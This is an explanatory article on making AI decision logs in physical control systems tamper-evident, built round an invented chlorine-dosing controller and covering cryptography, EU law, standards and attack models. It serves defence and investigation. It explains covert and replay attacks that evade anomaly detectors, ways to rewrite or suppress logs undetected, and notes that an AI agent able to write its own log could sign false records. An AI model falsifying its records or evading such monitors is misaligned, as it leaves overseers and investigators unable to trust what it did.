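# Detecting tampering with the outputs and logs of AI systems that control physical equipment

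## AI decisions in physical systems and the records they leave

A cyber-physical system joins computers, sensors and actuators in a loop, so that a computed output changes the physical world. Examples include cars with automatic braking, insulin pumps, hospital transport robots and water works. For most of the history of these systems, engineers wrote their rules by hand. Some systems now contain an AI model, a program that learned its behaviour from data, and engineers usually cannot tell from its code why it produced one output rather than another.

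The stored history of a model's behaviour is valuable after an accident, when an investigator wants to know what the sensors reported, which version of the model was running, what it commanded and when. A decision record holds these facts for one decision, and the log is the ordered collection of decision records. The people who keep a log sometimes have a reason to alter it, so much of the work on log tampering aims at tamper-evidence, which means that a checker can detect an alteration after someone has made it.

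In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies advise critical infrastructure operators to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components so that investigators can trace AI decisions later. They also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary machine and user accounts. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulation requires one.

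### Once round the control loop

"Operational technology" is the industry's name for programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard description of how it works. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command. The sensor's next reading reflects how the physical process responded, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes. Loops can also be nested, with the result of one serving as the set point of another.

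Now put an AI model in the controller's place. The model takes in the readings and outputs a number. Ordinary code around the model compares that number with fixed rules and sends it on as a command. The recorder, the component that writes decision records to the log, does its work just before the command goes out:

sensor → AI model → rule check → **recorder writes the decision record** → command → actuator → physical process → back to the sensor

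A decision record made after the model's output is checked, but before the equipment acts, covers the readings the model received, its output and the result of the check, but not the physical effect. Even a perfectly kept record can be misleading if a sensor is faulty or a valve is jammed.

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a "robotic black box" for hospital transport robots, modelled on the flight recorder. It is separate from the robot's controller and has its own power supply. It monitors the data traffic inside the robot, converts messages from several incompatible sources into one predefined format, timestamps them and stores them. The prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, writing to a database on a memory card. Its purpose is to help technicians diagnose faults rather than to preserve evidence, and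 its filters can discard readings that differ only insignificantly from the last ones. This matters little to a technician, but an investigator who finds a gap in the data has to work out whether the filter or a person caused it.

AI has more direct control in some of these loops than in others. According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models in the layers close to the machinery, for instance to spot anomalies or forecast maintenance, while large language models mostly work on the business side, on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before an operator notices it. The following example involves the kind of control they warn about. An accurate record matters most in such cases because no person approved the individual decisions or can testify to them.

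### The running example: a chlorine controller

Water utilities add chlorine to kill microbes. Too little leaves the water unsafe, and too much irritates the eyes and upsets the stomach. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* set an enforceable maximum of 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for public water systems.

Researchers have used neural networks to control water chlorination, so far in simulation. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) evolved small networks to set how much chlorine to inject at five points in a model pipe system. They used a simulator because researchers can't experiment on a water supply that people are drinking from. The networks received chlorine readings from 17 places and flow readings from two pipes, and they set the doses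 every five minutes over a simulated three days. In some runs, the simulator released pathogens or organic matter into the pipes. The networks received no direct measurement of these events, only their usual readings.

This example uses an invented, simplified plant. An AI controller at the outlet of a treatment works sets the chlorine dose once a second, using only readings of the flow and the chlorine concentration in the treated water. Its one rule is that the dose must not exceed 4 mg/L. This simplifies the real regulation, which limits the chlorine remaining in drinking water rather than the amount a plant adds, some of which reacts away before anyone drinks the water. A small local controller converts the dose into a pump speed. At a flow of 400 litres per second, a dose of 2.1 mg/L requires the pump to deliver 840 milligrams of chlorine every second.

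One decision a second makes 86,400 decision records a day. Here is one of them, with invented values:

| Field | Value | What it tells a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48213 | The record's place in the day's count, which starts from 0 at midnight |
| Time | 2026-05-12, 13:23:33 UTC | When the controller decided |
| Sensor values | chlorine 0.80 mg/L; flow 400 L/s | What the model had to go on |
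| Model hash | 9f3c…e1a7 | Which model file was running |
| Dose commanded | 2.10 mg/L | The model's output |
| Rule check | pass (2.10 ≤ 4.00) | Whether the output obeyed the rule |

The sequence number and the time are deliberately redundant. At one decision a second, record 48213 should fall 48,213 seconds after midnight, at 13:23:33. The model hash is a fingerprint computed from the model file. It is more useful than a version name because anyone can save a changed file under an old name. The last field depends on a specification, a set of rules written in a formal language that a program can check. This plant's specification has one line.

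Suppose the model actually commanded 6.10 mg/L at 13:23:33 and the check failed. That night, an employee edits the log, changing 6.10 to 2.10 and "fail" to "pass". The result is the table above, and nothing in it looks wrong. To detect the change, a checker needs information beyond the six fields, and cryptography provides that information.

### Hashes, encodings, authentication codes and signatures

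A cryptographic hash function turns a message *m* of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash:

*h = H(m)*

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 256-bit hash, whether the message is one decision record or a model file of many gigabytes. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different messages with the same hash, so two files can be compared by comparing their hashes. There is also no known practical way to recover an unknown message from its hash if the message is too random to guess.

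However, a hash function uses no secret key, so the employee who changes 6.10 to 2.10 can compute the hash of the new record and store it in place of the old one. The hash exposes the change only if the checker has a copy of the original hash that the employee could not alter.

There is a practical snag before any of this works. A hash function operates on bytes, and one decision record can turn into bytes in many ways. A program might write the dose as 2.1 or 2.10, put the time before or after the sensor values, or give the hour in UTC or in local time. A person sees the same record each time, and the hashes all differ. Even common data formats cause trouble here: Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, note that programs for reading JSON and XML, two standard text formats for data, do not all follow identical specifications. The remedy is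 a canonical encoding, a fixed rule that gives each record *r* exactly one string of bytes and never gives two different records the same string:

*enc(r) = enc(r′)* if and only if *r = r′*

Each record must have exactly one encoding, which no other record shares. If the same record can be encoded in two ways, unaltered records will fail their checks and operators will learn to ignore the alarm. A forger can also swap one record for another without changing the hash when both have the same encoding. It is easy to cause this second fault by accident. For example, a program that joins fields without marking where each one ends will write both the pair "1" and "23" and the pair "12" and "3" as "123".

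A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret. The recorder and the checker share a key *k*, and the recorder uses it to compute a short tag for each record:

*t = MAC<sub>k</sub>(enc(r))*

The checker recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two tags. The employee in the example, who does not have *k*, cannot produce a valid tag for the altered record. MACs are quick to compute, which suits small devices, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the plant and its regulator share the key and then disagree about a record, a court cannot tell from the tag which of them wrote it.

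A digital signature gets round this by splitting the key in two. The recorder keeps a private key *sk* for signing, and anyone may have the matching public key *pk* for checking:

*σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(enc(r))*, and *Verify<sub>pk</sub>(enc(r), σ)* gives true or false

A digital signature lets a regulator, an insurer or a court check a record without being able to forge one. Signatures need more computation than a MAC and, in most schemes, take up more storage. They must also remain secure for as long as the records are kept. A large quantum computer could break the signature schemes most commonly used today, so the preprint *Formal Decision Traces for Data-Driven Verification and Post-Quantum Attestation* proposes signing AI decision records with ML-DSA, a scheme that NIST standardised to withstand attacks by such computers.

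A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed those bytes. A thief who has copied the key can also produce valid signatures, and a recorder that receives a false sensor reading will sign it like any other.

### Cyber-resilience, and how a plant differs from an office

Detecting altered records is one part of *cyber resiliency*, which NIST's glossary defines as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions affecting systems that depend on computers. The concept assumes that attackers sometimes get in despite the best protective measures, as Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues write in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*. A defence that only tries to keep them out will therefore fail completely at some point. Li and Zhu (2025) go further in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, arguing that absolute security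 is neither achievable nor affordable.

At the water plant, anticipating an attack might mean training staff to dose by hand. The plant withstands the attack if chlorination continues while the AI controller is out of action, perhaps at a fixed, less efficient dose. Eigner and colleagues count this kind of degraded operation as part of resilience, provided that the essential functions continue and full service returns in time to meet the system's purpose. Recovering means putting a known good model back in control, and adapting means closing the route the attacker took. To recover and adapt, staff need to know when the trouble began and what the controller did from then on. If the attacker could rewrite the log without being detected, staff who rely on it may investigate the wrong period or the wrong machine.

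Methods that make office systems resilient do not transfer directly to a plant. The most obvious difference is time. An accounts server can usually take an extra second over a request, but the chlorine controller has only one second to read its sensors, run the model, check the rule and issue the command. Any hashing or signing that the command has to wait for must fit in that same second. NIST considers high delay unacceptable in operational technology, along with any security measure that impairs safety. Restarting a machine may not be an option either, since operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead.

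Physical harm also can't be undone by restoring a backup, as a corrupted office file can. At a flow of 400 litres per second, a wrong chlorine dose that lasts one minute enters 24,000 litres of water, and correcting the log afterwards does not remove it. NIST therefore ranks security goals for these systems in a different order from the one usual in offices, with safety first, then integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. A stranger who could change the chlorine log or the dose would be a much more serious problem than one who could only read the log.

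Many control devices have little spare memory or computing power, and older ones may lack encryption, error logging or even password protection. They also stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office machines, so a recorder installed today may still be signing records with today's methods in the late 2030s. The devices are often exposed to attackers. NIST notes that components can be isolated and hard to get to, and that wireless links expose equipment to people nearby who never touch it. A pumping station may stand unattended behind a fence. A car or delivery robot may be in its owner's possession for its whole working life, and after a crash the owner has a strong interest in what the log contains.

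## What it means for a decision record to resist tampering

### Tamper-proof, tamper-resistant and tamper-evident

Nobody could alter a tamper-proof record by any means. A tamper-resistant record is hard to alter, perhaps because it sits in a locked cabinet or on storage that prevents overwriting. A tamper-evident record may be easy to alter, but a checker can tell afterwards that someone did. The safety button on a jar lid works this way, since it pops up once someone has opened the jar but does not keep a poisoner out.

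Few engineers would call a log tamper-proof, because whoever runs the machine usually has the time, tools and passwords to change the log. Overwriting a value also leaves no reliable trace, as when the employee at the water plant changed 6.10 to 2.10. Locks and permissions slow outsiders down, but the people who administer a log can generally get past them. Trained people can also defeat some physical seals quickly with simple tools.

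Detection is a more modest goal, and cryptography is well suited to it, provided that the checker holds some evidence, such as the original hash, that the employee can't reach. Call the log that the recorder wrote *L*, the log that someone later presents *L′*, and the checker's evidence *e*. A design is tamper-evident if

*check(L, e)* = accept, and

*check(L′, e)* = accept with only negligible probability, for any *L′ ≠ L* that an attacker can produce.

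A tampering check must always accept an unaltered log and almost never accept an altered one that an attacker can produce. An attacker who can replace both the log and the evidence used to check it can avoid detection. A claim that a log is tamper-evident therefore means little until the designer specifies what the attacker can and can't do.

Even a sound design only works if somebody runs the check, and detecting a change doesn't recover the original record. A regulator who sees a failed check knows that record 48213 is not what the recorder wrote, but can't tell from the check that the dose was 6.10. An employee who can't forge the log can still destroy the evidence by overwriting all of it with nonsense, even though any checker will notice. Plants therefore also need backups and some tamper-resistance.

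### Eight properties of a trustworthy record

An investigator who calls a log trustworthy could mean several different things, and a log can have some of these properties while lacking others.

| Property | Definition | For record 48213 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered content | Every record in the log matches, byte for byte, one that the recorder wrote | If the recorder wrote 6.10, the log still contains 6.10 |
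| Fixed order | The records stand in the order in which the recorder wrote them | It comes after 48212 and before 48214 |
| Completeness | Every decision made has a record, and nobody has removed any | It is one of 86,400 records for the day |
| Single history | Any two copies given to checkers are identical, or one is an earlier, shorter version of the other | The regulator and the insurer see the same record |
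| Known origin | The device and model named in the record produced the output | The plant's own controller produced it, running model 9f3c…e1a7 |
| Reliable time | The recorded time differs from the true time by no more than a stated margin | The controller decided at 13:23:33, give or take half a second |
| Compliance with rules | The output satisfies the specification | The dose was at most 4.00 mg/L |
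| Truth about the world | The measurements match the physical quantities to within the sensors' stated error, and the equipment carried out the command | The water really held 0.80 mg/L of chlorine, and the pump delivered the dose |

Here, origin, time, compliance and truth describe the record as the recorder first wrote it, so a later edit violates only the requirement that the content be unaltered. This keeps the definitions separate, but in practice a checker who can't rule out an edit also can't rely on the recorded time, model or measurements.

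Records can be in the right order but have the wrong times. This happens if the controller's clock runs ten minutes slow all day. The error might not matter much for the chlorine log on its own, but it would matter if an investigator had to match the log against a hospital's records of when patients fell ill.

Completeness depends on what the designers decided to record. The water plant's designers chose one record for each decision by the model, so a log could be complete by that standard and still omit the moment an operator switched to manual dosing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. A claim of completeness should therefore list the events it covers.

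A single history is a separate requirement because a dishonest operator can keep two internally consistent logs and give one to the regulator and the other to the insurer. This is called equivocation, and neither recipient can detect it without comparing their logs or consulting a third party.

Whether an output complies with the rule depends on the output, not on what the "rule check" field records. A software bug could make that field wrong, so a careful checker repeats the comparison of 2.10 with 4.00.

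### Five cases at the water plant

When the employee changes 6.10 to 2.10 and "fail" to "pass", the edit alters the record's content. It doesn't change the order or number of records, and the time, origin and sensor values in the original record were all correct. The log still has a single history unless someone copied it before that night. If the regulator did, there are now two conflicting versions of record 48213. Compliance failed earlier in the day, when the model commanded more than 4 mg/L, and the edit only hides this.

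Suppose instead that the employee deletes the last hour of the day. The remaining records, 0 to 82,799, are all genuine, in order and correctly timed, but the log is incomplete. Deleting an hour from the afternoon would leave a gap in the sequence numbers, but deleting the last hour does not. A hash chain, which ties each record to the one before it, also fails to reveal this deletion unless a witness outside the plant has stored the log's latest hash and length. Because the plant makes one record per second, a checker who expects 86,400 records will see that 3,600 are missing. If a system makes decisions at irregular intervals, the checker doesn't know how many records to expect.

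Suppose nobody alters the log, but an engineer's test program runs the model once more between two scheduled decisions and sends the result, 6.10 mg/L, to the pump by a route that bypasses the recorder. Completeness fails because this decision was never recorded. The other properties, including compliance, still hold for every record in the log, since the only decision that broke the rule is missing. The sequence numbers and times agree, and hashes and signatures protect only records that were written. To find the missing decision, an investigator needs another source, such as the pump's own count of the chlorine it delivered.

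A recorder that works correctly can also record a wrong sensor reading. Dirt on the chlorine probe, or an attacker tampering with its cable, might produce a reading of 0.80 mg/L when the water contains 2.00 mg/L. The model commands 2.10, the rule check passes, and the recorder signs the record with its genuine key. The record lacks truth about the world but has the other seven properties. The signature doesn't show that the reading is wrong, so a checker has to compare the reading with other sensors or with what is physically possible.

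Finally, suppose the controller and recorder lose power from 23:00 to midnight. Their log ends at record 82,799, just like the log with the deleted hour, but no property fails because the controller made no decisions during the outage. Completeness depends on what happened at the plant, so one of two identical files can be complete and the other incomplete, and the checker needs evidence from outside the file to tell which is which. A separately powered recorder, like the black box for hospital robots, could keep recording that the controller was silent. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), supports this practice by counting the absence of an expected change as an event. A real outage can also make a log incomplete without any tampering, if the last few records were still in memory when the power failed.

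### Safety, explanations, secrecy and availability

A log can have all the record-keeping properties and still document a dangerous decision. The unedited record 48213, which shows a dose of 6.10 and a "fail", is an example. Compliance doesn't guarantee safety either. The plant's only rule is a maximum, so a controller that adds no chlorine all day complies 86,400 times, even though the water leaves the plant undisinfected. Better record-keeping wouldn't fix this fault in the specification, but an accurate log would help someone discover it.

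A trustworthy record also does not explain why the model produced its output. It contains the inputs and the output, and an engineer who has kept the model file may be able to rerun the same inputs and get 2.10 again, but this confirms only what the model did.

Confidentiality means keeping a record from people who shouldn't read it. The water plant could publish its chlorine log every night without weakening the log's integrity, and publication might make later edits riskier. A delivery robot's log shows where it has been and perhaps whom it met, so its owner may need secrecy as well. Encryption alone doesn't ensure integrity, because with some ciphers an attacker who can't read a message can still change chosen parts of it. Availability is also separate from integrity, because an investigator can't use an intact log if a fire has destroyed the only copy.

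### What European law asks of a log

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used as safety components in the supply of water. The chlorine controller might qualify if it were used in the EU, although lawyers could dispute whether equipment that runs the process, rather than protecting it, is a safety component.

The European Commission's *Article 12* text sets out the main duty, which is that high-risk systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so it doesn't require any particular field for a chlorine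 controller.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At one decision a second, that is nearly 16 million records. An operator may lawfully delete older records unless another rule requires them, so a checker must be able to tell scheduled deletion from tampering.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. This covers an intruder who changes the chlorine dose, but fits much less well with a plant employee who edits the log after the event. None of the four articles mentions tamper-evidence.

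These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the law, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

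Whether Article 12 implies tamper-evidence is debatable. In Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a developer of log-signing software concedes that Article 12 doesn't say "tamper-proof" but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected. The developer has a product to promote, but CEN's draft supports the argument. It interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system was working for an authority or provider to verify that it operated as approved. An authority can hardly verify that from logs the company could have rewritten undetected.

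On the narrower reading, a company could meet Article 12 with ordinary access controls. The article concerns a system's ability to record events. Legislators added specific requirements where they wanted them, as with biometric identification, but added none on alteration. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes what the centre expected logging standards to contain. It covers events, triggers, timestamps, versions and a tested logging plan, but not the detection of altered logs.

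The narrower reading fits the text of Article 12 better, though the broader one fits its purpose. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a company that relies on access controls alone may comply with Article 12 and still find that nobody believes its log after an accident. A perfectly signed log that leaves out the relevant events would not serve the article's purpose either, so the Help Net Security article goes too far when it claims that any implementation built on its signing principles will do so.

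### The draft standards

Technical standards may narrow the dispute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

The European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026. It includes a subclause on log protection and defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which merges several of the properties in the table above. For example, the chlorine record with the false sensor value is unaltered, but few people would call it accurate. The draft also goes further than the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Where harm is irreversible, companies must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which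 could take a long time for an illness that develops slowly.

Its international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970, whose draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires organisations to identify their security requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality. Standards use "shall" for requirements, but the draft mentions checking data for tampering only in a list of activities that logging "can" include. Its documentation rules do require organisations, where applicable, to justify the accuracy of their timestamps and specify what the system does when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. Both would help an investigator looking into the missing hour at the water plant.

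The draft relies largely on access control to protect stored logs. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes rules on who may read, write or delete logs, along with persistent storage and secure backups. These measures make a log tamper-resistant, but they don't help much against an administrator with write permission.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final-draft stage, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for the European draft, adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If they use this measure for prEN 18229-1, a request for an explicit tamper-evidence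 rule would come too late for the first edition.

### The rule for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have addressed manipulation more directly. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. Each car with such a system must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records events such as activation, deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. The regulation requires the stored data to be adequately protected against manipulation, such as erasure, and gives "anti-tampering design" as an example of protection. Manufacturers can choose the method, so the rule doesn't guarantee that an outside checker could detect a change.

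This is partly due to the device's purpose. According to session notes collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working party wanted the data mainly to monitor safety and establish when the automated system was in control. It accepted that people might also use the data to decide liability, but this was not a primary goal. In June 2025 the UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) as a reference document, while a working group explored how to include such provisions in its planned regulation on automated driving.

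Missing entries are also harder to detect in a car's log than in the chlorine log. The storage system writes an entry only when one of the listed events occurs, so nobody knows in advance how many entries a journey should produce. If the entries have no sequence numbers and an owner erases a takeover request, the remaining entries may look like the record of an uneventful drive.

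## Who can tamper, where and when

An attack model sets out what an attacker can reach, what the attacker knows and when the access begins. A car owner who wants to erase the record of a takeover request needs access only to the stored log, and only after the journey. Someone who wants to make the same car steer wrongly has to reach a sensor or the steering command while the car is moving, and would benefit from knowing how the car will respond.

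### Reach, knowledge and timing

An attacker at the water plant's chlorine sensor can change the AI model's input without touching any software. Someone who replaces the model file changes the model's decisions, but an uncompromised recorder will log a different model hash. The command channel to the pump comes after the recorder, so tampering there changes the dose but not the record. Whoever controls the recorder chooses what goes into the log. An attacker with write access to the stored log can alter records of past events but not the chlorine in the water. A stolen signing key does no harm on its own, but a thief who can also write to the log can replace records with false ones that pass the signature check.

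Someone attacking the running plant benefits most from knowing how the plant behaves, for example how far the chlorine reading rises when the pump speeds up. Editing the log requires other facts, such as the record format and whether the regulator already has a copy.

Timing matters because hashes and signatures protect a record only from the moment the recorder computes them. If an attacker falsifies the sensor reading just before 13:23:33, the recorder signs the false value. If the attacker instead changes the record that evening, the signature makes the change detectable, provided the attacker can't get the signing key. However, an attacker who waits until evening may know which records are damaging.

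### Attacks on outputs

Control engineers describe attacks on a running plant with a little algebra. Let *y* be the sensor's reading and *u* the controller's command. An attacker on the connections between them can add something to each:

*ỹ = y + a<sub>y</sub>* (the reading the controller receives)

*ũ = u + a<sub>u</sub>* (the command the actuator receives)

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks of this form false data injection. The added terms are zero on any channel the attacker can't reach. If the chlorine sensor reads 0.80 mg/L and the attacker adds −0.30, the model receives 0.50 and will probably raise the dose.

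In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and later sends them in place of the current ones. The added term is then the old reading minus the current one. In command substitution, the attacker changes the command instead of the readings, so the controller sends 2.10 mg/L and the pump receives 6.10 mg/L. If the attacker doesn't also tamper with the sensors, this is fairly easy to notice, because the chlorine reading soon rises higher than a dose of 2.10 mg/L could explain.

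Researchers usually assume that the operator runs an anomaly detector, a program that predicts each reading from earlier readings and commands and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. Anand and colleagues define an attack as stealthy if it never makes the difference exceed that threshold. Sensor noise would cause constant false alarms if the threshold were zero, so operators have to set it higher, which lets some small injections of false data go undetected.

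A covert attack falsifies both sides at once. The attacker changes the command, works out what the change will do to the sensor reading, and subtracts that amount. Suppose that every extra 1 mg/L of dose raises the chlorine reading by 0.60 mg/L. The controller commands 2.10, the attacker raises this to 4.10, and the chlorine in the water climbs from 0.80 to 2.00. The attacker subtracts 1.20 from each reading, so the controller still receives 0.80. Writing *G* for the plant's response to a command,

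*ỹ = G(u + a) − Ga = Gu*

and the attack term *a* disappears. The decision record shows a chlorine reading of 0.80, a dose of 2.10 and a "pass", while the pump delivers more than the plant's limit.

The cancellation is exact only if the plant is linear, meaning that the effects of two doses add up, and the attacker knows *G*. An attacker who wrongly estimates the response at 0.50 will subtract 1.00 and leave an unexplained 0.20 in the reading. Anand and colleagues note that a covert attack is provably undetectable if the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. This result applies to a detector that uses only the received readings and the controller's own commands, so a technician who tested a sample of the water would still find 2.00 mg/L.

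### The three-axis attack space

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) compares these attacks by the resources they need. Its "attack space" has three axes: prior knowledge of the system model, disclosure (the ability to read live data) and disruption (the ability to change or block data, or to physically interfere with the equipment).

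| Attack | Model knowledge | Disclosure | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Reads live data | None |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None for the data part | Records readings | Replaces readings with old ones |
| Bias injection, a slow false data injection | The system's long-run response | None | Adds a constant error to readings, commands or both |
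| Zero-dynamics attack | An exact model of the plant | None | Changes commands in a pattern that the sensors don't register |
| Covert attack | Full | Reads readings and commands | Changes readings and commands |

Command substitution has no single position in this space. A crude version needs only disruption, but hiding it takes more knowledge or access. Replay requires little knowledge of the plant because genuine old readings look right. However, an attacker who can replay only some of the sensors may need to know how the parts of the plant affect one another, since readings from the other sensors could reveal the attack.

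Teixeira and colleagues tried four of the attacks on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks, controlled over a wireless network. In the replay test, the attacker began replaying old readings from one sensor after about 90 seconds, then opened a tap ten seconds later and emptied one of the tanks. The replay continued until the water levels had recovered, at about 280 seconds, and the detector raised no alarm. A slowly growing bias on one command and one reading made a tank overflow, again without an alarm. The zero-dynamics attack triggered the alarm, but only after a tank had run dry. Denial of service had little effect, even with a 90 per cent chance of losing each sensor message, because the controller reused the last reading it had and the rig was already holding steady.

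These were demonstrations on a small rig, and the researchers chose part of the alarm threshold for illustration, so the results don't give a detection rate for real plants. They do show that an attacker can cause damage unnoticed without a detailed model. This matters because, according to Anand and colleagues, much of the literature assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system, which is a deliberate worst case. It also commonly assumes that an attacker can reach the sensors or the actuators but not both, which excludes covert attacks. That assumption seems too favorable to the defender when the attacker has taken over the controller, because every reading and command passes through it.

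### Attacks on the log

Alteration means changing the content of a stored record, as when the employee changed 6.10 to 2.10. Inserting a record that the recorder never wrote also counts as alteration. Deletion removes records from within the log, and truncation removes them from the end, as when the employee removed the last hour of the day's records.

Reordering changes the position of genuine records. It would achieve little in the chlorine log unless the attacker also altered each record's number and time. But in a car's event log without sequence numbers or reliable times, swapping the records of a takeover request and a collision could change who appears to have been in control.

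Backdating means giving a record an earlier time than the true one. An employee who turns the recorder's clock back before a run of bad doses can make them appear to have been given during someone else's shift. The recorder writes and signs these records as usual, so nobody has to alter them afterwards. Equivocation means showing different versions of one log to different checkers, and neither version has to contain a flaw.

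Two further attacks happen before a record exists. Suppression at source keeps a real decision out of the log, for example by bypassing the recorder, as the engineer's test program did. Fabrication at source feeds the recorder false data, which it logs and signs as usual. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed on a robot arm that data falsified before it enters a protected communication channel is still authenticated as genuine when it arrives.

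Fabrication at source overlaps with false data injection. A false chlorine reading can reach both the model and the recorder, so a single act may change the dose and corrupt the evidence about it.

### Four adversaries

In the standard model of a network attacker, called Dolev-Yao after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, the attacker controls every message on the network but can't break the cryptography or use a key without first obtaining it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which proposes an audit system for groups of robots and AI agents, lists reading, delaying, reordering, replaying, dropping and injecting messages as things such an attacker can do. In its full model, the attacker may also control some of the participants and forge or delete entries in the audit record.

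A Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network but can't break the cryptography. If one is between the plant's recorder and the log server, changing a value in a record from 6.10 to 2.10 would invalidate the record's signature. The attacker can still discard the record, delay it for an hour or resend yesterday's record. Yesterday's record has a valid signature, so the server must also check the date inside it.

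The link from the chlorine sensor may have no such protection. Teixeira and colleagues wrote in 2012 that industrial control systems commonly sent measurements and commands over unprotected channels. A network attacker on such a link can inject any reading. Anand and colleagues warn that adding cryptography there can introduce delays and rounding errors, which may make a control loop unstable.

An intruder who takes over the recorder poses a different problem, because the signing key may be inside it. If the intruder seizes the recorder and its key at 14:00, every record from then on could be false, since the intruder can sign anything. If the recorder has used one key all day, the intruder can also rewrite earlier records from that day and sign them again. A recorder can prevent this by regularly replacing its key and erasing the old one. This protection is called forward integrity.

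The exact break-in time is a simplifying assumption of the model. If the evidence only places the break-in between 13:00 and 14:00, an investigator has to treat records 46,800 to 50,399 as doubtful, including record 48213. A stolen delivery robot poses the same problem if nobody noticed when it disappeared.

The operator or manufacturer may be able to tamper with the log without breaking in. Du and Chen point out that after an accident, the machine vendor, the algorithm provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all have reason to blame one another. Some of them may also hold the log. An operator that owns the recorder, the storage and the key can rebuild the entire log. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool for AI agents, describes an operator who deletes a day of embarrassing records and recomputes the hashes, which leaves the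 file internally consistent. The tool addresses this with a witness outside the operator's control, because a witness run by the operator would give a customer no proof.

A manufacturer that writes the recorder's software can also leave awkward events out of the logs of a whole fleet before any accident happens. But neither kind of company can take back a copy that the regulator already has, and both usually depend on employees who might refuse to help or might tell someone.

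An insider with a valid key can sign false statements without stealing or forging anything. An AI agent that can write to its own log is such an insider. Du and Chen's guarantees assume that nobody steals a key. They don't treat false signing by an insider as an attack on the record, because the record correctly attributes the statement to the person who made it. That reasoning works if each person has a separate key and signs only their own messages, but less well at the water plant, where the key belongs to the recorder. If four technicians can use that key, an investigator can't tell from the recorder's signature which of them wrote a false record.

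### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software written to attack industrial controllers, and its best-known target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that its final goal was to reprogram the controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operators.

The plant's centrifuges were linked in groups called cascades. An early version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and the rising pressure strained the centrifuges.

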